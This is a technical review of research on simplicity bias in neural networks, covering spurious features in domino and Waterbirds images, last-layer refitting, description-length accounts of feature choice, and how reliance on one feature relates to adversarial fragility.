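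Kirichenko and colleagues call this procedure Deep Feature Reweighting. They discard the last layer of a trained network, keep all its other weights fixed, and fit a logistic regression to the remaining activations, using held-out images with balanced combinations. A penalty on the size of the new weights helps the regression drop unhelpful activations.

At 99% and 95% agreement, the refitted networks were nearly as accurate as networks trained on the bottom half alone, for all three pairings. At 100%, refitting still gave high accuracy on 7 versus 9 and on coats versus dresses, but not on cars versus trucks. These results are compatible with the 2020 domino experiments, which measured only reliance, and only at 100% agreement.

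The researchers also replaced the digit with a black rectangle, without refitting anything. That test is harder to interpret. A 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a blank area looks more like a 1, and a network could still be answering from the top half of the image.

### A control with networks trained only on digits

High accuracy after refitting does not prove that the network learned the complex feature from the domino images. To test whether it did, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone, then refitted the last layer on balanced domino images.

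| Bottom half | Trained on digits only, then refitted | Trained on dominoes at 100% agreement, then refitted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | About the same as the control |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | About the same as the control |

The networks in the middle column had not been trained on images of clothes or vehicles before the refitting step. They could still separate coats from dresses because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image. Filters that respond to the strokes of a digit also respond to the outline of a sleeve, and a logistic regression can combine those responses into a fairly good classifier.

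The control therefore weakens the most striking result at 100% agreement. The domino network's accuracy on coats and dresses was high, but training on digits alone would have given about the same accuracy. For cars and trucks, both accuracies are low, since guessing is right half the time. Having the second feature in the training data clearly helped only the network trained with 7s and 9s, whose error fell from about 8% to 1%. This is probably because a few pixels distinguish most 7s from most 9s, so the feature gets a useful gradient from the first step, before the top digit has reduced the loss.

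The control does not affect the results at 99% and 95%. There the refitted domino networks did better than the digit-only networks on all three pairings, so they must have learned something from the bottom half.

Yunis reaches a more favourable conclusion about the original dominoes, finding that networks generally do pick up the photograph. Yunis tested this by keeping only the top ranks of a trained network, which are the largest components of its weights. But Yunis's probe told cars from trucks with 65% accuracy, close to the 61.4% in the control. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different networks and probes, though it suggests that filters learned from digits could account for much of the information the probe found.

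### Birds, backgrounds and pretrained networks

Waterbirds is a standard dataset for studying spurious features. Each image shows a land bird or a water bird pasted onto a land or water background, and the task is to identify the type of bird. In the usual version, the background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, leaving 240 mismatches. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on several versions and tested each network twice, once on ordinary images and once on the same birds against a plain grey background.

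| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The background strongly affected the first column but hardly affected the second. Even the network trained only on images with matching backgrounds could identify the bird almost as well as one trained on birds alone, as long as the test image had no misleading background.

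These networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before they saw Waterbirds images, so they probably started with features useful for recognising birds. The third row therefore shows that further training did not erase these features even though they were redundant, which is a weaker result than showing that the networks learned them from scratch. The networks also did not rely entirely on the background, since worst-group accuracy would then have been zero rather than 38.4%.

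The researchers then reversed the task, so that the network had to identify the background and the bird was the spurious feature. When the two agreed perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on images with the bird removed. The bird did more harm than we would expect if the background were simply the easier feature. On the original task, they also found that a network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. That pattern resembles the formula z = 4d + v, in which changing only the last layer's weights can change which feature determines the answer.

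Refitting the last layer on balanced images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network to reduce its loss on the worst group, reached 91.4%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the average gives most weight to images with matching backgrounds, where relying on the background helps. Refitting also helped on three other benchmarks:

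| Benchmark | Task and spurious feature | Worst-group accuracy before | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour; gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Whether two sentences contradict; negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments; mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Refitting achieved less when the researchers tried to change a network's preference for texture over shape, which evidently depends on the earlier layers too. On images where the two conflicted, a standard ImageNet network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

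### When the digit only narrows the choice

In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) gave networks a photograph of an object together with a digit. The label was always the type of object, and each digit appeared with two types, so the digit narrowed down the label but did not determine it.

| Digit | Photographs it appeared with in training |
|---|---|
| 1 | Car, cat |
| 2 | Truck, dog |

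The digit narrows the answer to two classes, either car and cat or truck and dog. The network can then choose between them by recognising whether the photograph shows a vehicle or an animal. During training, the network doesn't have to learn how cars differ from trucks or how cats differ from dogs, because the digit already distinguishes them.

Du trained a ResNet-18 on these images and tested it on every combination of digit and photograph. The network relied on the digit first. When the digit was 1, it answered "car" or "cat" 99.73% of the time, and it classified nearly all dogs as cats. Its overall accuracy was about 50% because half the test images had a digit that matched the wrong pair.

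Du then refitted the last layer on data in which digits and photographs were no longer linked. The baseline in the table is a network trained on the photographs alone.

| Network | Correct class | Correct broad category (vehicle or animal) |
|---|---|---|
| Before refitting | 49.24% | 96.83% |
| After refitting | 68.12% | 97.55% |
| Baseline | 87.75% | 98.30% |

Dividing the first column by the second gives the accuracy on the finer distinction among images whose broad category the network got right. This accuracy was about 51% before refitting, 70% after, and 89% for the baseline. Guessing would give 50%, so refitting recovered roughly half of the baseline's margin over chance. The network had learned the part of the complex feature that training required, but had only partial information about the part that the digit made redundant.

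Even that partial information may not come from learning to tell cars from trucks. Features that separate vehicles from animals could also help a little in separating cars from trucks, just as filters trained on digits helped with coats. A network trained only to separate vehicles from animals would be the right control.

### Why a few mismatched images matter

The results change sharply between 100% and 99% agreement, even though 1% of the car-and-truck dominoes is only about 80 images. Kirichenko and colleagues set aside a fifth of the 10,000 photographs, which left about 8,000.

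So few images can have such a large effect because the gradient is much larger for images the network gets wrong. Suppose a network uses only the digit and gives every image a score of 4.6 in the direction the digit indicates. With cross-entropy loss, an image's gradient is scaled by about 0.01 if its digit agrees with the label and 0.99 if it disagrees. If 1% of images disagree, the two groups' effects on the digit's weight cancel, and the weight stops growing. But both groups push the photograph's weight in the same direction, because the photograph matches the label in both, so the network keeps getting a signal to learn the photograph. At 100% agreement, there are no disagreeing images and the signal fades.

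*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses this competition in a two-layer ReLU network. The label is the XOR of two input bits, and a third bit agrees with the label except on a share λ of the examples. The paper proves that if λ is small enough relative to the number of input bits, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third bit agrees with the label and 0% where it disagrees. This remains true after training that would be enough to learn XOR if the third bit were uninformative. The weights for XOR grow only slightly from their random starting values, so in this case the complex feature is unlearned as well as unused.

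For larger λ, they give a simplified calculation for a single hidden unit. The simple feature's score settles at

γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ),

and the XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ*.

The table shows the results of these formulas for an XOR weight that starts at 0.001. The last column gives, relative to the first row, how long the weight takes to overtake the simple feature.

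| Share of examples that disagree | Score γ* | Growth rate R | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | 31 |

As the share approaches zero, the time grows without limit. The formula is better for comparing levels of agreement than for predicting the number of training steps. In one simulation of the full network with 10% disagreement, XOR remained heavily suppressed. The paper leaves a full proof for this case open.

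Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found a similar pattern with parity features and unlimited fresh data. Up to a threshold, agreement between the simple and complex features had little effect on how long the network took to learn the complex one. Above that threshold, the delay rose steeply. There was still a delay when the simple feature was nearly as complex as the other one. Even at 99% agreement, the network eventually learned the complex feature perfectly.

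They also found that the two features ended up in largely separate groups of hidden units. The units for the simple feature kept responding to it after the network had learned the complex one. Refitting works because the new last layer can reduce the weights on one group without disturbing the other. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same separation in their simulations when disagreement was common enough for the network to learn XOR.

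### How much does the last layer account for?

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of the damage is in the last layer and how much is in earlier layers. They blended a small MNIST digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph, using all ten classes. The digit matched the photograph's class in most training images. They chose the digit at random in the rest, which made up either 1 in 128 or 1 in 16 images.

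They then compared networks trained on these images with networks trained on clean data, in which every digit was random. To isolate the last layer, they trained a copy of it on clean data while the layers below learned from the skewed data. The table shows error rates on clean test images for a ResNet-18 trained from random weights.

| | Random digit in 1 of 128 images | Random digit in 1 of 16 images |
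|---|---|---|
| Whole network trained on clean data | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Whole network trained on skewed data | 48.4% | 25.6% |
| Only the last layer trained on clean data | About 18% | About 13% |

A clean last layer removed about three quarters of the extra error in the first case and two thirds in the second. Most of the remaining extra error came from the block of layers just before it. So even when some images break the link between digit and class, the network can learn a poorer version of the complex feature, and this effect is larger when such images are rarer.

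Tsoy and Konstantinov call this remaining loss "forgetting". They measure it by comparing a network trained on skewed data with one trained on clean data, so the result does not show that the first network ever had the missing information.

### When is the feature really lost?

Networks most clearly fail to learn the complex feature when the two features always agree and the complex one is much harder. On two-class dominoes, the network learned little more about cars and trucks than a network trained only on digits. On the ten-class dominoes described earlier, probes identified the object about half as often as in a network trained on the photographs alone. When the gap in difficulty was smaller, as between the top digit and a 7 or 9, the network learned the second feature even at 100% agreement, but its predictions still followed the first.

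No study here gives a gap in complexity beyond which a feature disappears, and the three pairings differ in contrast and variety as well as complexity. The threshold for how often the simple and complex features must agree is better known, but only roughly. Kirichenko and colleagues found good representations of all three complex features at 99% agreement and tested nothing between 99% and 100%. The threshold also depends on the length of training and the amount of data. Marty and colleagues predict that networks move from simple to complex features as the training set grows, once the better fit justifies a longer description.

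Some analysis methods can also make a feature seem absent when the network still uses it. *Representation biases* (2025) warns that simple features tend to dominate a network's activations, even when the network also computes complex ones. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, can therefore miss a complex feature that affects the output. Similarly, Hermann and Lampinen found that when networks were trained to report both an easy and a hard feature, their activations overall closely resembled those of networks trained on the easy feature alone.

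## How much more predictive must the complex feature be to win?

There is no fixed margin, because whether a network switches to a more predictive feature also depends on how hard that feature is to learn and how many training examples the simpler one fails on. Shah and colleagues trained networks that relied entirely on a feature that was right 95% of the time, even though 49 other features were always right. Marty and colleagues found that networks switched to the more accurate feature once the training set was large enough.

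### One noisy feature against 49 perfect ones

Shah and colleagues made their linear feature ambiguous for 10% of the examples. Its value for these examples lies anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, whatever their label, in the gap between the usual intervals that contain the other 90%. A threshold at zero classifies half of the ambiguous examples correctly by chance, so the linear feature can give at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 coordinates is a 7-slab feature that is enough on its own for 100% accuracy.

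The researchers trained fully connected networks on 40,000 examples, with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units. For each of the six designs, they tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, allowing up to 10 million updates, and kept the combination with the best accuracy on separate validation data. A network that used the slabs would have been easy to spot because its accuracy would have been above 95%.

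The selected networks classified between 94.0% and 94.9% of new examples correctly. Shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to about 50%, while shuffling the slabs had no effect. But networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature reached about 100% accuracy using the slabs.

In a related experiment, half the examples were ambiguous, so the linear feature was right only 75% of the time. Networks still relied on it alone and stayed at 75% accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because Shah and colleagues deliberately chose a training set small enough for the networks to overfit.

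### Fitting the noise instead of switching

A threshold at zero on the linear feature misclassifies about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples. The selected networks misclassified far fewer, with training accuracy between 98.4% and 99.9%. Learning a slab feature would also have raised test accuracy, but it stayed near 95%, so the networks must have memorised individual training examples that the threshold misclassifies.

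The networks with one hidden layer can't have fitted the 4,000 ambiguous examples using the linear coordinate alone. If we sort these examples by that coordinate, their labels change about 2,000 times, but the output of a network with 300 ReLU units can bend at most 300 times along a line. The networks must have used the other coordinates to tell individual examples apart, without learning the slab pattern. Once a network has memorised an example, that example's gradient is close to zero and no longer pushes the network towards the slabs.

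Memorisation may not be the whole explanation, though. With weight decay above 0.0005, the networks could not fit the noise, and training and test accuracy stayed at 95% even after 10 million updates. The networks kept making errors on the ambiguous examples but still didn't learn the slabs. But weight decay this strong might also interfere with learning a slab rule, which needs sharp bends, and the run that learned the slabs on their own used a weight decay of only 0.0005.

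### What a more complex rule costs

Marty and colleagues treat learning as a compression problem. Imagine sending someone the labels for N inputs that they already have. You first describe a rule for predicting the labels, then send whatever extra information is needed to recover the actual labels from its predictions. Apart from a constant that is the same for every rule, the expected length of the message in bits is

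L(p) + N × (excess loss per example),

where L(p) is the length of the description of rule p. A label costs −log₂ of the probability that the rule gave it, and the excess loss is how much more this comes to, on average, than with the true probabilities. The description is a fixed cost, while the cost of inaccuracy grows with the dataset. A complex, accurate rule therefore becomes cheaper than a simple, rough one when N exceeds

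N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (excess loss_simple − excess loss_complex).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule for classifying images by colour takes 50 bits to describe and is right 75% of the time, while a rule that uses shape takes 3,000 bits and is always right. If the colour rule gives each of its answers a probability of 75%, encoding the correct labels takes another 0.81 bits per image on average. For 1,000 images, colour needs 50 + 811 = 861 bits in total and shape needs 3,000. For 10,000 images, colour needs 8,163 bits and shape still needs 3,000. The totals are equal at 2,950/0.811, or about 3,600 images.

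The next table changes only the accuracy of the colour rule.

| Accuracy of the simple rule | Excess loss per example (bits) | Examples needed before the complex rule is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 | 3,600 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 10,300 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 36,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 259,000 |
| 100% | 0 | Never |

On this account, an advantage of five percentage points is enough for the complex feature to win with 20,000 examples but not with 5,000. Doubling the extra length of the complex rule would double every number in the last column.

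### Coloured digits and watermarks

To test whether networks behave this way, Marty and colleagues trained them to classify handwritten digits, coloured red or green, as at least 5 or below 5. They divided the images into two groups and reversed the colour code between them, so that red meant "at least 5" in one group and "below 5" in the other. In some experiments, a watermark in the last column of pixels showed which group an image belonged to. The watermarks were random patterns, with a different set for each group, so a network had to memorise them before it could use them to interpret the colour.

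The researchers set how well each cue predicted the label. These are the highest accuracies possible in their two main experiments:

| | Colour alone | Digit shape | Colour and watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 75% | 100% | Not available |
| 50 watermark patterns per group | 50% | 85% | 100% |

They estimated L(p) for each cue by prequential coding, training networks on datasets of increasing size in which only that cue carried information. They then trained other networks on the full images and shuffled one cue at a time to see which mattered most.

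Without the watermark, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on digit shape when they had more. Across all the configurations tested, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. In the plot, the predicted values are also close to the observed ones, which a high correlation alone doesn't guarantee. Networks switched more gradually than predicted, using some of both cues near the switching point, whereas the theory compared only rules that use one cue or the other.

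The second experiment shows that more data can make a network less reliable. With a moderate number of examples, the networks relied on digit shape, which was right 85% of the time and would have kept working with new watermarks. With more examples, they switched to combining colour and watermark, which was perfect on the training distribution but useless for images from a new group. When there were more patterns, the networks needed more examples before they switched. Marty and colleagues conclude that a bias towards simplicity can protect a network when the dataset is large enough to rule out a crude shortcut but too small to make the network adopt an elaborate one.

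The test used small fully connected networks and 32 × 32 images, because estimating L(p) requires training from scratch many times. Its main result is that the speed at which a network learns each cue separately can predict which cue it will use when both are present. The test doesn't establish that networks minimise description length in general.

### Predictive or merely easy to pick up?

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied a feature's predictivity (how often it gives the right label) separately from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They made a feature more available by amplifying it, so that it accounted for a larger share of the variation in a 100-dimensional input. They could also make it less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers.

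Some reliance on the less predictive feature can be justified, since two imperfect features together may predict better than one. The researchers therefore compared each network's answers on a grid of 900 points with those of the statistically best classifier, and counted only reliance beyond that classifier's as shortcut bias.

When both features were right 90% of the time, networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they also favoured a less predictive feature over a more predictive one. In one set of experiments, the less predictive feature was right 85% of the time and the other 90%, but the less predictive one was amplified 64 times as much. Deeper networks had a larger bias. In a separate comparison, networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than linear ones.

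A theorem for wide two-layer networks describes how amplification trades off against predictivity. Let a be a feature's amplification, and let μ be its average distance from zero in standard deviations, which determines its predictivity. Under several approximations, a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, while a linear network has no such preference. If one feature is 90% accurate (μ = 1.28) and another is 85% accurate (μ = 1.04), the less predictive feature should have more influence in a ReLU network once its amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the other. The theorem gives little information about the size of this bias. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, so it could be tiny at modest amplification.

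In these amplification experiments, both features need just one threshold, so the number of thresholds cannot explain the preference. Hermann and colleagues similarly found that a ResNet-18, given images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, favoured the shape that covered more pixels, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably than the other shape's colour. Their 100-dimensional experiments used 3,200 training examples, so it remains unclear whether a larger set would have corrected the bias there.

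More capacity can also help. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) varied how complex a boundary the core feature required. At a fixed capacity, models relied more on the spurious feature as that boundary became more complex, while larger models relied on it less. This is compatible with the effect of depth, because extra capacity is more useful when the core feature needs a complicated boundary than when a single threshold is enough.

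A feature's amplification is easy to set in synthetic data but hard to define for a photograph. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure for realistic datasets. It uses a matrix computed from the network's gradients to identify the patterns the network learns fastest, then scores a feature's availability by how closely the feature's labels align with those patterns.

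### How many counterexamples does a language model need?

Models that process text show the same dependence on ease of learning. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) began with a synthetic task in which each input was a list of ten numbers. The spurious feature was whether the list contained a 2. The target feature, which always determined the label, was one of four patterns. At first, the two features agreed on every example. The researchers then replaced some of the 200,000 training examples with counterexamples that had the spurious feature but not the target.

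They measured how hard each feature was to learn by prequential coding, the method that Marty and colleagues later used.

| Target feature | Code length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|
| The list contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 176 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 398 |

The spurious feature took about 400 bits. When the target was the presence of a 1, counterexamples in 0.1% of the data were enough for the network to use it without error. The network failed when the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, even with counterexamples making up a large share of the data.

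The two-part code length leads to the same answer in both cases. The first target takes no more bits to encode than the spurious feature, so any disagreement between them favours the target. For the last target, in the most extreme dataset, where half the examples are counterexamples, a rule based only on the spurious feature would take about 138,000 bits, well below the 398,000 for the target. The comparison is rough because, as Lovering and colleagues note, overfitting inflated the larger code lengths.

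Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned language models, including BERT, T5 and GPT-2, to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one of the 20 datasets, the target was whether a verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. The easier the target was to extract from the pretrained model than the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the model needed to rely on the target. They caution that they did not show that this relationship is causal. Making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning would be a more direct test. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the result to models trained by reward.

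### Fresh data and repeated data

The parity experiments of Qiu and colleagues show why a small advantage in accuracy can take so long to matter. Let λ be the share of examples on which the simple and complex features agree, so the simple one is right with probability λ. At the start of training, the simple feature gets the larger gradient if

2λ − 1 > r,

where r is the strength of the complex feature's initial signal divided by that of the simple one. In one of their settings, the simple feature is a parity of 4 bits, the complex one is a parity of 10, and the input has 20 bits. Ignoring constants, r is then about 1/8,000. A simple feature that is barely better than chance would get the larger gradient.

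After the network has learned the simple feature, the gradient for the complex one falls to 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be if the simple feature were uninformative.

| λ | Remaining share of the gradient |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 4% |
| 100% | 0 |

In the experiments, learning slowed sharply when agreement exceeded about 80%. The networks that still learned the complex feature at 99% agreement kept receiving new examples. With a fixed set of 20,000 or 40,000 examples, the network never learned it well in many runs.

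Even when the complex feature wins, the simple one keeps some influence. If λ is 95% and the network can use only the simple feature, the score that minimises the cross-entropy loss is 2.9 in the direction the feature indicates. If the complex feature then contributes a score of 3, the best contribution from the simple one falls to 1.6. The network now correctly classifies examples where the two features disagree, with a score of 1.4, but it is less confident than when they agree. As the complex feature's score grows further, the best contribution from the simple one levels off at about 1.5, half its original value.

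### Why the slab features might still have lost

The compression account seems to conflict with the result for the noisy linear feature. A linear rule that recognises the ambiguous examples needs about one bit for each of their labels and almost nothing for the rest, which averages 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. A slab rule should therefore win if its description is less than about 4,000 bits longer than the linear rule's.

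A slab rule is far shorter than that when written out. It needs a direction in 50 dimensions and six thresholds, which take 560 bits at 10 bits per number, compared with 510 for the linear rule. After 500 examples, the slab rule's better predictions should make up for the extra 50 bits.

But Marty and colleagues measure a rule's length by how much data the network needs to learn it. While the network is still guessing, each label takes about one bit to encode. If the network needs 10,000 examples to learn a slab feature, the rule is roughly 10,000 bits long and becomes worthwhile only beyond 100,000 examples. With 40,000 examples, the same network could then learn the slabs when they were the only feature and still ignore them when the linear feature was present. Both results would occur if learning the slabs took anywhere between about 4,000 and 40,000 examples.

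Once the network has learned the linear feature, only the 4,000 ambiguous examples still produce large errors, and therefore large gradients. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, all 40,000 examples had to be classified by the slabs. Training on 4,000 examples with slabs alone would be a closer comparison.

The training procedures differed as well. Shah and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 passes through the same data, which gave the networks plenty of time to memorise, while Marty and colleagues stopped when improvement stalled. Memorising reduces the training loss, which gradient descent acts on, but it doesn't reduce the two-part description length, because it moves the bits for the ambiguous labels from the corrections into the description of the model.

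Alternatively, the compression account may fail here because gradient descent cannot get from the linear rule to a slab rule in any practical time. A larger training set would help to decide. If networks switched to the slabs when given a million noisy-linear examples, too few informative examples would explain the original result. If they stayed at 95% even with a constant supply of new examples, the training procedure would be the obstacle. The parity results with fresh data make the first outcome plausible, but parity and slab features may behave differently.

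### When the features always agree

None of this helps when both features are right on every example. The excess loss is then zero for both rules, so the simpler one wins at every dataset size. The factor 4λ(1 − λ) is also zero. In the original domino images, a network trained on the photographs alone was right only about 95% of the time, so accuracy also favoured the digit. Collecting more such images would not shift the balance towards the photographs.

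Rare disagreements have no effect until they appear in the training set. If the features disagree once in 100,000 examples, a random set of 50,000 has about a 60% chance of containing no disagreement. More data from the same source would eventually include some, unless the features agree by construction. Adding even a few images that break the pattern can have more effect than collecting more data, as the dominoes with 99% agreement showed.

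## Does relying on one feature explain adversarial fragility?

Relying on one feature explains only part of adversarial fragility, even on the datasets built to show the link. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a network misclassify it. In principle, a network that relies on one feature is easier to attack than one that combines many. On the synthetic data and the dominoes, the most damaging perturbations fell almost entirely on the simple feature. But adversarial training made the domino networks far more robust even though they still ignored the photograph, and some rival explanations attribute fragility to networks using too many features. The link is still a conjecture for natural images.

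### Why more features should help

In the 50-coordinate synthetic data, every value lies at least 0.1 from the nearest threshold. If a model reads only the linear coordinate, an attacker can push an example at 0.1 past zero with a change of just over 0.1. If the model takes a majority vote over all 50 coordinates, the attacker has to move 25 of them across their thresholds even to force a tie. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the perturbation must have a length of at least √25 × 0.1 = 0.5.

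Shah and colleagues make the argument with a classifier that averages a score from every coordinate. If each score is the distance to the nearest threshold, the attacker needs a perturbation of length at least √50 × 0.1, or about 0.71. No classifier can guarantee more, because two examples of opposite classes can differ by as little as 0.2 in every coordinate. They are then about 1.41 apart, so a perturbation of about 0.71 moves either one to the midpoint between them.

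| Classifier | Shortest perturbation that can work | Smallest limit per coordinate that can work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear coordinate only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Majority vote of 50 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average of 50 distances | 0.71 | 0.1 |

The last column shows that the advantage depends on how we measure the size of the perturbation. If the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the attacker can move all 50 at once, and using more features doesn't guarantee any extra robustness.

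The margin also describes only the examples closest to the decision boundary. In LMS-5, a perturbation of length just under 0.5 can flip the one-feature model's prediction on about 44% of examples, but it can't flip any of the vote's predictions. At length 0.8, however, a perturbation can flip almost all of the vote's predictions but only 78% of the one-feature model's, because many examples lie far from the linear threshold.

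### One perturbation for every input

A universal perturbation is a single change that an attacker adds to every input. Shah and colleagues computed such perturbations for their trained networks and measured how much of the allowed change was made to the simple feature.

| Dataset | Simple feature | Share of the budget | Share if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | Linear coordinate | 99.6% | 2% |
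| MS-(5,7) | 5-slab coordinate | 99.9% | 2% |
| Dominoes | Digit | 99.3% | 50% |

On each synthetic dataset, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks had nearly the same universal perturbation. On the dominoes, the perturbation for DenseNet121 changed a few pixels of the digit and none of the photograph. Shah and colleagues use this to explain transfer, the common finding that a perturbation made for one network also fools others. If the networks all rely on the simplest feature, an attack on that feature works against all of them.

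These results agree with the randomisation test about where the networks are sensitive, but they are less informative about how fragile the networks are. To reduce accuracy on LMS-5 to 50% through the linear coordinate alone, a fixed change has to move every positive example past zero, including those at 1, so its length must be about 1, half the coordinate's range.

### Adversarial training on the dominoes

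At each step of adversarial training, an attack algorithm searches for the change to each input that most increases the loss, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. The network then trains on the changed input with its original label. Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

Shah and colleagues trained three image networks this way on dominoes, with a limit of 0.30 on the change to each pixel.

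| Network | Robust accuracy, standard training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.000 | 0.991 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.000 | 0.981 |
| ResNet50 | 0.001 | 0.982 |

Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 99.9%. According to the paper's text, the adversarially trained networks still ignored the photograph. The paper's table seems to contradict this, because a column headed "CIFAR10-Randomized Accuracy" gives values of about 0.5, which would mean that shuffling the photographs reduced the networks to guessing. But the column gives the same values for the networks with standard training, and the paper's other tests show that shuffling photographs did not affect those networks. The column is probably mislabelled and shows accuracy after shuffling the digits.

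If so, this experiment weakens the case that ignoring the photograph made the networks fragile. Both sets of networks ignored it, yet one set failed on almost every attacked image, while the adversarially trained set got at least 98% right. The two sets differed in how they used the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that extreme simplicity bias kept the adversarially trained networks from reaching the best possible robust accuracy, but at this attack budget those networks had less than two percentage points left to gain.

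The photograph may not have helped much anyway. A limit of 0.30 is ten times the limit Chang and colleagues used to attack CIFAR-10 classifiers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in both studies, a change that large could hide much of the difference between a car and a truck, while a white stroke on a black background would remain visible.

### Adversarial training on slab features

A second experiment made the complex features necessary for robustness. Each example had ten 5-slab coordinates with narrow gaps between the classes and ten 7-slab coordinates with gaps three times as wide. Shah and colleagues calculated that a classifier using only the 5-slabs could withstand perturbations of length up to 0.30, while one using all twenty coordinates could withstand perturbations up to 0.62.

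The experiment used two-layer networks and 6,000 training examples, enough for a 1,000-unit network to learn the 7-slabs under standard training. With 1,000 units per layer, adversarial training gave perfect robust accuracy for perturbation budgets up to 0.25. Shuffling the 5-slabs reduced these networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the 7-slabs had no effect. Adversarial training had therefore led the networks to combine several simple features, but no complex ones.

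At perturbation budgets of 0.30 and above, where the networks needed the 7-slabs to be robust, training failed and they did no better than guessing, even on unaltered examples. Widening the layers to 2,000 units did not help.

The failure fits the idea that networks can't easily be pushed towards complex features, but optimisation difficulties could also explain it. Networks with 200 units per layer already failed at a budget of 0.2, where the 5-slabs alone would have been enough. Large budgets can make adversarial training hard to optimise whichever features it needs, and Shah and colleagues attribute the failures to optimisation problems.

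### Features that predict well but break easily

According to a rival account, networks are fragile because they use every signal that helps, including ones too subtle for people to see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as a function f(x) that assigns a number to each input. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, where y is the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust.

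"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether real photographs contain predictive features that people don't notice. The researchers altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new dataset looked like ordinary pictures with wrong labels. Yet new networks trained on it classified the original, correctly labelled test images well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the class.

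They also built a dataset that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. For each original image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations in that network as the original. Standard training on these images gave good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they repeated the procedure with the activations of a standard network, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. The difference suggests that much of the fragility comes from the features present in the training data.

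This account is compatible with simplicity bias if non-robust features are also simple, but simplicity and non-robustness are different properties. In LMS-5, the linear feature is more robust than the slabs by the definition above. If f(x) is the class that a feature indicates, the linear feature stays useful until perturbations reach a length of about 0.55, while a 5-slab feature stays useful only until about 0.16. The networks relied on the feature that was harder to attack, and were fragile because they didn't combine it with others.

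Non-robust features don't account for every adversarial example either. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have constructed some that don't exploit such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of a particular set of weights.

### When using many features makes a network fragile

Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) that training can lead to a fragile network even when a robust one exists. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres are nearly orthogonal, and all points in a cluster have the same label. A robust two-layer network can have one hidden unit per cluster, with a threshold that keeps the unit inactive on all other clusters. An attacker then needs a perturbation of length on the order of √d.

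If gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches a low enough loss, it instead approaches a network that an attacker can fool by changing the input by a distance of order √(d/k). With d = 10,000 dimensions and k = 25 clusters, that distance is 20 instead of 100, ignoring constants. The same direction, up to sign, works for every input and every network that this training could produce.

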